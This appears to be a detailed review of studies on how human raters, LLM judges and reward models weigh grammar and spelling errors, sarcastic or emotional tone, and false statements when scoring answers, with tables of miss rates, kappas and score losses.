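The experts called ties about four times as often as GPT-4, which did so in 5.2% of comparisons. A tie can mean that a judge saw no difference between the answers or found two different flaws equally bad, and the verdicts don't show which. Crowd workers called ties less often than the experts, although their ratings differed less between answers. Workers who couldn't tell two answers apart may have picked one anyway.

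Wu and Aji report that the experts favoured the second answer. Their percentages work out to 89 verdicts for the second answer and 71 for the first in 200 comparisons. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in six, so this could easily be chance. Wu and Aji describe the crowd as "(almost) unbiased" in one place and as having a notable preference for the first answer in another. The results fit "(almost) unbiased", since the crowd chose the first answer only about 58 more times than the second in 5,280 comparisons, which is within the range of chance.

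The experts chose the longer answer in 51.9% of comparisons, the crowd in 57.1% and GPT-4 in 67.9%. Wu and Aji therefore call the experts the least biased towards length. But the experts rated every kind of 50-word answer below its 100-word version, by between 60 and 253 points, which suggests that they valued length more than the 51.9% implies.

### Agreement between the groups

Cohen's kappa was close to zero whenever one of the two judges was human, compared with 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude.

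| Pair of judges | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Crowd and experts | 0.08 |
| Crowd and GPT-4 | 0.11 |
| Crowd and Claude | 0.10 |
| Experts and GPT-4 | 0.09 |
| Experts and Claude | 0.14 |

Crowd workers and experts agreed with a kappa of 0.08. Given how often each group chose the first answer, the second or a tie, this means they gave the same verdict in about 43% of comparisons, compared with 38% expected by chance. The crowd workers and GPT-4 agreed in about 50% of comparisons, noticeably less than the figure of about 60% in Zheng and colleagues' study, although Wu and Aji consider the two results consistent.

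The kappas that involve experts were computed from 200 comparisons and have a standard error of about 0.06. The experts' agreement with the crowd is therefore barely distinguishable from chance, and the difference between Claude's kappa (0.14) and GPT-4's (0.09) is too small to show that Claude judged more like the experts.

Wu and Aji may be right that the low values reflect inconsistency among human judges, but the values can't establish this because they compare one group with another. Testing whether crowd workers agree among themselves would require several workers to judge the same comparison, and Wu and Aji report no such test. The experts might likewise agree well with each other but apply a different standard from the crowd's. The groups' overall ratings still differ in a recognizable way because averages are more reliable here than single verdicts.

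### Errors that nobody planted

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) approached the same question without planting errors. The study used 900 texts, which were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets. One group of crowd workers marked each text yes or no for ten types of error, including factual errors and "fluency" errors, meaning bad grammar or spelling. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The second group never saw the list of errors, so the list could not influence their scores.

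Hosking and colleagues then used a Lasso regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. In its usual form, Lasso chooses the weights b that minimize

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + α Σⱼ |bⱼ|

Here n is the number of texts, yᵢ is the score of text i, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the text has error j and 0 if not. The first term measures how badly the weights predict the scores. The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, so an error that adds little to the prediction gets a weight of exactly zero. Hosking and colleagues set α to 0.01.

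Six of the ten types received a weight. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors, and errors that misrepresented the material in the request, lowered it much less. Wu and Aji's crowd workers also deducted little for false statements.

The regression could not estimate a weight for grammar and spelling because the models hardly ever made such mistakes. Hosking and colleagues write that under 1% of outputs had fluency errors, while their table gives between 0.8% and 1.4% depending on who wrote the text. Both amount to about ten texts in 900. With the formula above, an error that occurs in a share p of the texts and is unrelated to the other errors must lower the average score by more than α / (p(1 − p)) points to receive any weight. For p = 0.011, the threshold is about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, so a grammar mistake could lower a text's score by half a point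 and still get a weight of zero. The study therefore shows that people gave factual errors little weight compared with refusals, but not whether factual errors got less weight than grammar mistakes.

Rarity does not explain the low weight of factual errors. Workers marked factual errors in about 6% of texts and refusals in about 2%, so the formula penalized refusals more, yet refusals still had the largest weight. Missed errors are a more serious concern. In a second experiment on 1,500 new texts, crowd workers marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, whereas Hosking and colleagues found them in 20.3% of the ordinary answers they checked themselves. The workers had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. If workers in the first experiment missed errors at a similar rate, most texts with false statements counted as error-free, and the regression would underestimate how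 much a false statement lowers a rating when a reader notices it.

The same experiment tested tone by giving the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or hesitant. An authoritative tone made factual errors harder for crowd workers to catch. They marked factual errors in only 2.2% of the authoritative answers, while the three researchers found them in 24.6%. For the hesitant answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%.

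Hosking and colleagues also paired some answers with an answer to a different question. Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though they had been instructed to judge facts independently of the request. Their bad overall impression seems to have affected how they judged accuracy. If grammar and spelling errors have the same effect, people may judge answers that contain them to be less accurate than they are.

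In their study, workers who checked a text for errors before scoring it gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than other workers' scores did. The tutorials on the criteria that Wu and Aji gave their experts could have had a similar effect, leading the experts to penalize false statements more than equally educated people without the training would.

### Newer human studies

No human study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have planted both language errors and factual errors in the same set of answers. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested people and language models on altered answers and found both vulnerable to varying degrees, but newer work covers only parts of the comparison.

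*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asked people to rate chatbot answers about medicine, gardening and mathematics before learning which were correct. Correct answers received an average accuracy rating of 3.776 and incorrect ones 3.628, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen correct answer would be rated higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 55% of the time, close to the 59% rate at which Wu and Aji's crowd favored sound answers over those with major factual errors. Many people, then, still fail to notice false statements, but the experiment did not test how they react to bad grammar.

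In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the strongest correlate of how factual people thought an answer was (coefficient 0.16), while information density had almost no association (0.01). These are correlations in ordinary conversations, and longer answers may really have been more accurate, so they don't prove that length misled anyone.

Two other studies used human judges in a different role. In one, *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), a human expert and an automated system each planted factual errors of increasing seriousness in answers to 20 questions, to test whether a machine can plant errors as well as a person. Two evaluators compared the quality of the planted errors without knowing which source had produced them. They agreed poorly overall, but they chose opposite sides in only 2 of 80 cases. In their other disagreements, one of them called a tie. The study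 did not test how much an error should lower an answer's score.

*JuICE* (2026) comes closer to weighing one kind of error against another. Its 44 annotators, native speakers from four countries, marked cultural and linguistic errors in model answers and rated the severity of each as high, medium or low. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1 marked the same answers in the same format, so people can be compared directly with recent judges. But the errors occurred naturally, so the researchers did not control their number or severity, and a label on a single passage does not measure how much that passage would lower the grade of the whole answer.

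## Do tests that plant one small error at a time find the same pattern?

Mostly they do not. Doddapaneni and colleagues planted small errors in otherwise unchanged answers. The judge they studied most closely, GPT-4 Turbo, penalized false statements more often than grammar mistakes and did not penalize most misspelt answers. Their judges date from 2024 or earlier. Newer studies have planted typos in answers scored by GPT-5 models and by reward models, but none appears to have compared planted grammar errors with planted false statements.

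### The test set and its measure

The test set is called FBI, for finding blind spots with an interpretable checklist. Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer 500 prompts, most of them from public test sets. The prompts fall into four groups: long-form writing ("How can I improve my time management skills?"), factual questions (what a capacitor does in a circuit), instructions with explicit constraints, and reasoning problems. GPT-4 Turbo then altered the answers in 22 ways, five or six for each group. Graduate students compared the altered answers with the originals and accepted a flaw only if they thought it should lower the answer's score. This produced 1,884 flawed answers. With the 516 harmless changes, the set has 2,400 altered answers.

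The grammar errors (92 cases) and spelling errors (100) are all in long-form answers. Of the 483 factual cases, 69 only omit a necessary fact. The other 414 contain a false statement, such as one with "magnetism" where the original answer had "electricity".

The study measures how often a flaw fails to change the verdict, which depends on the format:

- In single-answer scoring, the judge misses a flaw if it doesn't score the altered answer lower than the original.
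- In pairwise comparison, the judge sees the original and the altered answer in both orders. It misses the flaw unless it picks the original both times.
- With a reference answer, the judge sees the original as the reference and scores the altered answer out of 10. It misses the flaw if it gives a 10.

A judge that takes off one point and a judge that takes off five get the same credit.

### GPT-4 Turbo's misses

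These are GPT-4 Turbo's miss rates for the two groups that matter here. In all three formats it also had to explain its verdict.

| Format | Long-form writing | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scoring | 57% | 54% |
| Pairwise comparison | 77% | 46% |
| Scoring with a reference answer | 26% | 11% |

In all three formats, GPT-4 Turbo missed fewer flaws in the factual group than in the long-form group. But the long-form group is a poor measure of language errors, because it also includes inconsistent tone or terminology, muddled chronology, incoherence and vagueness. In plain scoring, GPT-4 Turbo missed 10% of the incoherent answers and 75% of those with muddled chronology.

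The study's appendix gives results for each kind of flaw. The table below uses those results for all eleven prompts that Doddapaneni and colleagues tried with GPT-4 Turbo, and its last column combines the five kinds of false statement. A rubric describes what each score means. A "named quality" is one aspect that the judge is prompted to grade, such as hallucination for factual questions.

| Prompt | Grammar missed | Spelling missed | False statement missed |
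|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, no explanation | 73% | 89% | 63% |
| Scoring with explanation | 57% | 80% | 53% |
| Scoring with a rubric | 84% | 96% | 69% |
| Scoring a named quality | 82% | 94% | 70% |
| Scoring a named quality with a rubric | 83% | 93% | 73% |
| Pairwise, no explanation | 65% | 88% | 46% |
| Pairwise with explanation | 87% | 95% | 43% |
| Pairwise with rules | 91% | 96% | 61% |
| Pairwise on a named quality | 63% | 89% | 36% |
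| Pairwise on a named quality with rules | 64% | 93% | 34% |
| Scoring with a reference answer | 11% | 14% | 4% |

GPT-4 Turbo missed spelling errors most often and false statements least often with every prompt. Its miss rates for grammar errors and false statements differ by 4 points in scoring with explanation, which is small enough to be chance, but by 19 to 44 points in pairwise comparison, which is much too large to be chance.

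However, the language errors and the false statements are in answers to different questions, and a judge may check an answer about capacitors more strictly than advice about time management, whatever the flaw. Asking the judge about hallucination also directs it to the planted error, but the difference appears even with the prompts that name no quality, so it doesn't depend on that hint.

In pairwise comparison with explanation, GPT-4 Turbo picked the correctly spelt answer in only 5 of 99 cases regardless of the order in which the two answers were shown. It called a tie in 56 cases, and in 38 its verdict changed with the order. It never picked the answer with the language error or the false statement in both orders. The only flaw it often preferred was an unfounded assumption about what the user wanted, picking the answer with that flaw in both orders in 43 of 81 cases.

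When GPT-4 Turbo explained its scores, it missed 23% of the planted calculation errors but 59% of the wrong numbers in factual answers. One likely reason is that a judge can redo a sum from the text but must already know a date to check it.

### Harmless changes as a control

A judge whose scores vary for no good reason will sometimes give a flawed answer a lower score by chance. The 516 harmless changes give an idea of how often this happens. When scoring with explanation, GPT-4 Turbo changed its score for 29% of them. It lowered its score for 20% of the misspelt answers, 43% of the ungrammatical ones and 47% of those with a false statement. The 29% may include scores that went up, so it probably overstates the rate of chance penalties. Even so, these results give no evidence that GPT-4 Turbo was reacting to the misspellings.

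GPT-4 Turbo's scores were steadier with a rubric. It changed its score for 4% of the harmless changes and lowered it for 4% of the misspelt answers, 16% of the ungrammatical ones and 31% of those with a false statement. On this evidence, it penalized false statements about twice as often as grammar errors and rarely penalized spelling errors. But the rubric also made it miss more flaws of almost every kind.

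### Gemini, Claude and Llama

Doddapaneni and colleagues ran plain scoring with explanation on three more judges, and all three seem to show the opposite of GPT-4 Turbo's pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 61% of the flaws in the long-form group and 73% in the factual group. Claude 3 Opus missed 74% and 84%, and Llama 3 70B missed 86% and 95%. Some of the more detailed percentages printed for Llama exceed 100%, so the next table uses case counts instead, leaving out cases without a recorded verdict.

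| Judge (scoring with explanation) | Grammar missed | Spelling missed | False statement missed | Incoherence missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57% | 80% | 53% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 82% | 71% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 87% | 86% | 83% | 20% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91% | 92% | 89% | 26% |

The reversal largely disappears in tests that plant one small error at a time. Claude and Llama missed language errors slightly more often than false statements. Gemini missed grammar errors slightly less often than false statements, but spelling errors more often. The group figures for long-form writing looked better mainly because all the judges were good at spotting incoherent text, which has little to do with grammar or spelling.

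These three judges are better described as missing nearly all small errors. Neither Gemini nor Llama reacted to false statements more often than to harmless changes, which kept every fact. Gemini changed its score for 29% of the harmless changes and lowered it for 29% of the false statements. Llama changed its score for 25% of the harmless changes but lowered it for only 11% of the false statements.

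GPT-4 Turbo may have had an advantage because it wrote the original answers. A false statement planted in one of them contradicts what GPT-4 Turbo had written, whereas another model may never have learned the fact. GPT-4 Turbo may also have been the better judge.

The other judges' results are closer to GPT-4 Turbo's when the judges compare two answers on a named quality, using set rules. Gemini missed 88% of the grammar errors, 97% of the spelling errors and 54% of the false statements. Llama missed 93%, 95% and 71%, though many of its verdicts are missing. Doddapaneni and colleagues left Claude out of this test because of its cost.

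### How many points the judges deducted

Only the study's results with a reference answer show how far scores fell. GPT-4 Turbo gave 72 of the 100 misspelt answers a 9, taking off one point, but it scored 76 of the 91 answers with a reversed claim below 8. This table shows how often each judge scored an answer below 8.

| Judge (scoring with a reference answer) | Grammar | Spelling | False statement |
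|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | 10% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5% | 1% | 27% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 6% | 20% |

Once they had the correct answer to compare with, all three judges made large deductions much more often for a false statement than for a language error.

A one-point deduction is weaker evidence that a judge noticed the error, because judges also took points off answers with harmless changes. With a reference answer, GPT-4 Turbo gave a perfect score to only 63% of those answers, and Llama to only 13%. Llama appears to catch almost every error in this format, but only because it hardly ever gave a 10. A score below 8 is probably a more reliable sign that the judge marked the answer down for the flaw itself.

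Prometheus 2, an open model trained specifically for grading, did not show this pattern. It scores out of 5, and with a general rubric it gave full marks to 48% of the ungrammatical answers, 46% of the misspelt ones and 44% of those with a false statement. It gave scores below 4 to 10%, 5% and 12% of them, respectively. So a reference answer does not guarantee that a judge will penalise falsehoods more heavily than grammar or spelling errors.

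### Errors that the explanation mentions but the score ignores

Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo read GPT-4 Turbo's explanations in the cases where GPT-4 Turbo had missed the flaw. For scoring with explanation, GPT-3.5 Turbo found that the explanation mentioned a mistake in 9 of 52 missed grammar cases, 11 of 80 missed spelling cases and 21 of 216 missed false statements (about 10%).

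The proportion was higher when the prompt named a quality. GPT-4 Turbo failed to lower the score for 288 false statements, but its explanations mentioned a mistake in 91 of those cases (32%). The figures were 7 of 75 for grammar and 3 of 94 for spelling. Asking about hallucination seems to have led GPT-4 Turbo to write about errors more often than to deduct points for them. But GPT-3.5 Turbo checked the explanations for any mention of a mistake, so some of the 91 may concern something other than the planted error.

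### Why this need not contradict the 2023 result

The pairwise results allow a rough comparison with Wu and Aji's 2023 experiment, in which GPT-4 ranked answers with faulty grammar last. If a verdict that changes with the order of the answers counts as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues count it, the results give the share of points each original answer wins against its flawed version. The shares for Wu and Aji's experiment come from the Elo ratings of the 100-word answers.

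| Flaw in the other answer | Sound answer's share, GPT-4 (2023) | Sound answer's share, GPT-4 Turbo (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 98% | 57% |
| Spelling | 82% | 53% |
| False statements | 60% (one minor) to 97% (several major) | 78% |

The penalty for false statements is within the 2023 range, but the penalties for grammar and spelling have almost vanished. The most obvious explanation is that the two studies planted different amounts of bad language. Wu and Aji's ungrammatical answers were meant to have at least five major mistakes in about 100 words, whereas the grammar errors in FBI are slips in long, otherwise fluent answers. A judge that deducts little or nothing for a slip but a lot for broken English would produce both results.

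The two studies also differ in which answers the judge compares. Wu and Aji's design makes it choose between an ungrammatical true answer and a fluent false one, while FBI compares each flawed answer only with its own original. A judge could therefore notice false statements more often than grammar errors in FBI and still choose the fluent false answer in Wu and Aji's test.

Other differences may have contributed. Wu and Aji's ungrammatical answers, which GPT-4 wrote from scratch, may have contained weaker advice as well as weaker English. The judge was also a later version of GPT-4 with different instructions. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each matters.

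In FBI, GPT-4 Turbo penalized small factual errors more than small language errors. This rules out the broadest reading of the 2023 result, that LLM judges penalize any language error more than any false statement.

### Typos in answers scored by newer judges

Of the tests covered here, *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) added the most spelling errors. Walsh and Ivan took 545 short answers that students had written about workplace and classroom dilemmas and randomly replaced, deleted or inserted letters. They then had an automated grader built on GPT-5 models score the answers again from 1 to 5.

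| Chance that each character is altered | Mean score | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.11 | – |
| 5% | 3.06 | −0.04 |
| 10% | 3.21 | +0.09 |
| 20% | 3.08 | −0.02 |
| 30% | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 35% | 2.80 | −0.25 |
| 40% | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| 50% | 1.70 | −1.28 |

Even the 5% setting damages many words. A five-letter word has about a 23% chance of at least one error at that setting (1 − 0.95⁵) and about an 83% chance at the 30% setting (1 − 0.7⁵). One sentence at the 30% setting begins "These esflts indicape that ofur ecsrind sytv", yet the grader scored such answers almost as highly as the clean ones. Pasting a second copy of the answer below the first lowered the score more (−0.24) than the 30% setting did.

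Walsh and Ivan, who work for the company that developed the grader, designed it to disregard language and score skills such as collaboration and problem-solving. The language models only pick out relevant features of an answer, and a regression trained on human ratings turns those features into a score. The result shows that current models can understand answers with very bad spelling and that a grader can leave spelling out of the score. A GPT-5 model asked simply which of two answers is better might still prefer the well-spelt one. Walsh and Ivan planted no false statements, so their figures can't be used to compare the effects of language errors and factual errors.

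In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), by contrast, typos, scanning errors and irrelevant extra words in student answers all made a language model's grades measurably less accurate. Replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy the most, in some cases because the synonym changed the meaning or broke the grammar. Less accurate grades are not necessarily lower, so this doesn't establish that the model penalizes typos.

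### Typos in answers scored by reward models

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test, *reWordBench*, on reward models, which are trained to output a score. They started from pairs of answers in which the better one is known. In one of their 28 alterations, they imitated typos by replacing a letter in 30% of the words with one from a neighbouring key. They altered the question and both answers this way, so the better answer should still have scored higher.

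They tested ten of the best publicly available reward models of December 2024. Most became 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate at picking the better answer. The largest drop was 17 points, from 83% to 66%, while one model improved by 6 points. For most of the models, rewording the text without adding typos lowered accuracy more. Both answers had typos, so the test measures how well a reward model judges content despite bad spelling, but not how much a misspelt answer would lose against a clean one.

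The same researchers also trained a reward model to depend less on wording. For a question x, an answer y with a human score s, and a paraphrase ỹ of that answer, training minimizes the average of

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α(RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²

Here RM is the score from the reward model. The first term trains it to match the human score, and the second penalizes any difference between the scores of the answer and its paraphrase. The weight α was 10. On ordinary chat questions, the average loss of accuracy across all the alterations fell from 15.3 points to 7.9, even though the training included only paraphrases. Developers can therefore train a judge to be less sensitive to surface form, but here the training also lowered accuracy on unaltered questions from 93.6% to 90.5%.

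### Learners' essays

If language models are stricter than people about grammar, their scores for essays by learners of English should show it. The evidence so far is indirect. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) found that Llama 3 gave lower scores to essays with more spelling and grammar mistakes, but the correlation was weak. The mistakes were not planted, so the lower scores may partly reflect weaker arguments by the writers who made more mistakes.

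*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared recent judges with human raters on several kinds of text, including learners' essays from the ELLIPSE collection. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the human score on 14% of the essay ratings, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 15% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 30%. A human rater matched the average of the other raters, rounded to a whole level, 51% of the time.

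All three models gave lower average scores than people did on six of the seven sets of texts graded on a scale. Most of those sets consist of dialogues and chatbot answers, so the models seem to be strict in general, and their low scores need not come from strictness about learners' grammar. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. They also cite 2026 work by Mathew and colleagues, which reports that language models grading essays penalize minor errors that people discount. That would fit Wu and Aji's finding, but essay graders are often supposed to assess language.

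Two other recent tests plant one kind of error at a time, but neither includes language errors. *BabelJudge* (2026) corrupts numbers, removes names, shuffles or cuts sentences, and adds repetition. *Can We Trust the Judges?* plants only false statements and deliberately keeps the grammar correct. No FBI-style comparison of grammar slips and false statements has yet appeared for any judge released since 2024.

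## How do judges weigh a sarcastic tone against a false statement?

In the only experiment that seems to have tested both, the judge penalized sarcasm far more. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, had a chatbot's answers rewritten in a rude, sarcastic tone and, in a separate set, changed one fact in each answer. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the sarcastic answers lost 96% of their score, compared with 13% for the false ones. But the sarcasm ran through every sentence, the false statement took up only one line, and the judge's instructions called for a friendly tone.

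### The experiment

Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard-Auto, a public test of 500 questions. A judge compares each of a model's answers with one from a fixed baseline model, here a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the model's score is its win rate. They altered answers from a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta.

GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers in three styles, with instructions never to change the core meaning. For the "bland" set, it used as few different words as possible. For the "concise" set, it made each answer as short as it could. For the "sarcastic" set, it made the tone "as cynical, sarcastic, rude and jeering as possible" to annoy the reader. The researchers made the "wrong" set themselves by changing one important fact in each answer, such as by replacing "always" with "never".

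GPT-4o mini, in its July 2024 version, then judged each set against the same baseline answers. The loss is the percentage by which the score fell:

loss = 100% × (score before − score after) / score before

The last column of the table shows what each loss would mean if the original answers had won half their comparisons.

| Change to the answers | Loss | Win rate, if 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | 8% | 46% |
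| Wrong (one fact) | 13% | 43.5% |
| Concise | 63% | 18.5% |
| Sarcastic | 96% | 2% |

Converting these win rates to rating points with the Elo formula allows a rough comparison with Wu and Aji's experiment. On the same assumption, the false statement lowered the rating by about 45 points and the sarcasm by about 676. In Wu and Aji's experiment, with GPT-4 as the judge, one minor factual error lowered it by 67 points, several major ones by 621, and faulty grammar by 711. Feuer and colleagues call their planted errors major, but the penalty for the false statement is about what one would expect for a minor error.

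The difference between 8% and 13% may be due to chance. Feuer and colleagues note that the 95% margin on an Arena-Hard score can reach 4 points near the middle of the scale. With a starting win rate of 50%, the bland and wrong answers would be only 2.5 points apart. The losses for concise and sarcastic answers are far too large to be due to chance.

### One answer in five versions

In the published example, a user wants a chatbot that can answer questions about CSV files (plain-text tables) and PDFs. The original answer is roughly 400 words long and covers the design, steps and software. Below is a paraphrase of one piece of advice as it appears in each version.

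| Version | Advice about the data taken from the PDFs |
|---|---|
| Original | Normalize it and format it like the CSV data, so that it is easy to query. |
| Wrong | Don't normalize it, and format it differently from the CSV data, so that it is easy to query. |
| Bland | The same advice in almost the same words. |
| Concise | Keep the PDF and CSV data consistent. |
| Sarcastic | Make it all pretty and consistent, since nobody could put up with chaos. |

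The wrong version differs from the original only in one false line. The line is bad advice, but it concerns a side issue, and a reader could spot the mistake without expertise because the advice defeats its own purpose. The sarcastic version mocks the user's idea in its first sentence, jeers at nearly every step, and ends by saying the user will need luck.

The sarcastic version also lost content, despite the instructions. It leaves out the step of choosing a question-answering library, what each PDF tool does, and what to test the chatbot on. It also calls the process "convoluted", which a reader could take as a criticism of the plan. Some of the 96% may therefore be a penalty for weaker advice.

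The bland version, by contrast, hardly differs from the original. It replaces "fantastic" with "great" and "receives" with "gets", so the 8% loss is weak evidence of how the judge treats really dull writing.

The original answer may already have been flawed. It expands "DQA" as data quality assurance, but the user probably meant document question answering. If a small model's answers already contained mistakes like this, one more would make less difference than in a correct answer.

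### The judge's instructions

Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's usual instructions with their own, which listed five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The style criterion called for a "conversational and friendly" tone unless the user specified otherwise, so a judge that marked down a jeering answer was following the instructions. But the criterion didn't specify how much a bad tone should count against correct advice, and the judge let tone outweigh nearly everything else.

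The new instructions may also have made false statements harder to catch. Arena-Hard normally has the judge write its own answer first and then correct any mistakes in the two answers it compares. Feuer and colleagues told the judge not to write an answer. They found elsewhere that dropping this step had little effect on models' scores, but that check used unaltered answers, so it doesn't show whether writing an answer first helps a judge find a planted error.

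The correctness criterion covered both facts and language, since it required answers to be factually correct and free of typos. It also stated that short answers usually score higher on correctness, and the conciseness criterion stated the same. The concise answers still lost 63%. Part of that loss is probably justified, because GPT-4o mini was told to cut "helpful tips" when it shortened them. Length may affect current judges less, since *Reliability without Validity* found almost no preference for longer answers.

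In a side experiment with the same judge and another Llama 3 8B fine-tune, Feuer and colleagues added references to the answers to see whether seeming authoritative would raise the score. The score fell by 48% or 49%, depending on where they placed the references, and the judge often called them unnecessary. Genuine but unneeded references thus lowered the score more than a false statement did. Perhaps this judge reacts most to whatever stands out, and one altered line in a long answer doesn't stand out.

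Feuer and colleagues think a good judge would have preferred the sarcastic answers to the wrong ones, because sarcasm makes an answer only slightly less helpful, while a false statement makes it dishonest. Someone building the chatbot could follow the sarcastic advice and get a working result, whereas the wrong advice would cause trouble at one step. But a company choosing a model for customer service might reasonably prefer one that makes occasional mistakes to one that insults every customer. The 13% loss is easier to criticize when the false statement is dangerous than when it concerns table formatting.

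### Style grades and overall verdicts

Feuer and colleagues also had judges grade each answer on the five criteria before giving an overall verdict. They then calculated how closely the scores on each criterion followed the overall score across the models they tested. The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in versions from 2023 and 2024.

| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score (Pearson) |
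|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

A Pearson correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The style score therefore predicts a model's overall score almost perfectly. Feuer and colleagues take this to mean that judges give style more weight than the instructions call for.

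The correlation is weaker evidence for that claim than the rewriting experiment. The models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny 2022 model, to versions of GPT. Better models tend to both write better and get more facts right, so both scores would rise with the overall score even if only one of them affected the judge's verdicts. Correctness accounts for about 78% of the variation in the overall score (0.881²). In the rewriting experiment, the model, questions, baseline and judge stayed the same, so something in the rewriting must have caused the loss.

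The judge may also have formed an overall impression and graded style to match it, which would be a halo effect. Feuer and colleagues' analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o is compatible with this. They looked for underlying factors that could explain the grades, and the largest, which they call "Quality", was related almost equally to completeness (0.839), correctness (0.809) and style (0.805). Together, their three factors imply a correlation of about 0.81 between the style and correctness grades. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found even higher correlations on the same test, above 0.93 for most criteria. When grades are this closely correlated, it is hard to tell which one determines the verdict.

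Averages over many questions also hide how loosely the grades and verdicts are connected in single cases. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), the criterion grades could explain 74% of the variation in individual verdicts for GPT-4o mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, a model that reasons before answering. The rest comes from chance or from considerations outside the stated criteria.

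### Cheerful, sad, angry and fearful answers

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested tone by giving judges instructions that named helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, but no preferred tone. For 500 questions in mathematics and science, GPT-4 Turbo wrote one clear answer and one muddled answer of similar length, both meant to be correct. After a judge chose between them, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote one answer in an emotional tone and the judge chose again.

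The table shows how often each judge changed its verdict when the better answer became emotional. For the last column, GPT-4 Turbo instead made the better answer's reasoning completely illogical but kept its conclusion.

| Judge | Cheerful | Sad | Angry | Fearful | Illogical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 34% | 36% | 36% | 92% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32% | 73% | 63% | 75% | 97% |
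| GPT-4o | 27% | 66% | 76% | 65% | 98% |
| GLM-4 | 23% | 69% | 62% | 73% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 99% |
| Qwen2 72B | 27% | 69% | 72% | 76% | 94% |

Chance explains very little of this, because the judges gave the same verdict at least 97% of the time when Ye and colleagues repeated a comparison unchanged. When the worse answer was made emotional, the judges changed their verdict in only 1% to 13% of cases. They were therefore penalizing the emotional answer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the OpenAI models, did so least.

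Rudeness can't be the whole explanation, because sad and fearful answers don't insult anyone and mostly lost about as often as angry ones. Even cheerful answers did worse than neutral ones. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that judges may mistake polite or emotional wording for quality, but these judges mostly preferred answers with no emotion. That preference may be reasonable, because repeated laments make the solution to an equation harder to follow, and a judge could penalize it for lack of clarity.

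The last column compares tone and substance more fairly than Feuer and colleagues' experiment does, because both changes affect the whole answer. Every judge turned against illogical reasoning more often than against any emotion. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time for illogical reasoning and 76% for anger. This counts against the idea that judges always put tone before substance. But a judge can spot illogical reasoning without knowing any facts, and the conclusions were still correct, so the test doesn't show how judges would treat a fluent answer that is false throughout.

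One of Ye and colleagues' examples contains a false statement that nobody planted. The question is whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page that runs from "lever" to "litter". Both answers correctly say no, but the better one wrongly says that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet, when it comes before "lever". Claude 3.5 Sonnet called this answer accurate and chose it. After GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the answer in an angry tone, Claude still called it accurate and repeated the false claim about the alphabet, but chose the other answer because "the confrontational tone might be off-putting to some users".

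### Tone and newer judges

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between sarcasm and false statements with a judge released since 2024, though the newer studies cover parts of it.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested 18 judges for twelve kinds of bias, including bias from emotional tone. For each kind, they started from 500 pairs of answers that people had already compared. To separate bias from ignorance, they counted only the cases in which the judge had originally picked the right answer. They treat a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 as mistaken, but one that gives up a correct verdict because the tone changed as biased. Their example of emotional bias pairs a regretful answer that correctly says 0.9 is greater than 0.11 with a delighted one that says the opposite. The pairs in the test itself, however, differ in general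 quality, not only in truth. Zhou and colleagues found that judges vary widely in how susceptible they are to the twelve biases.

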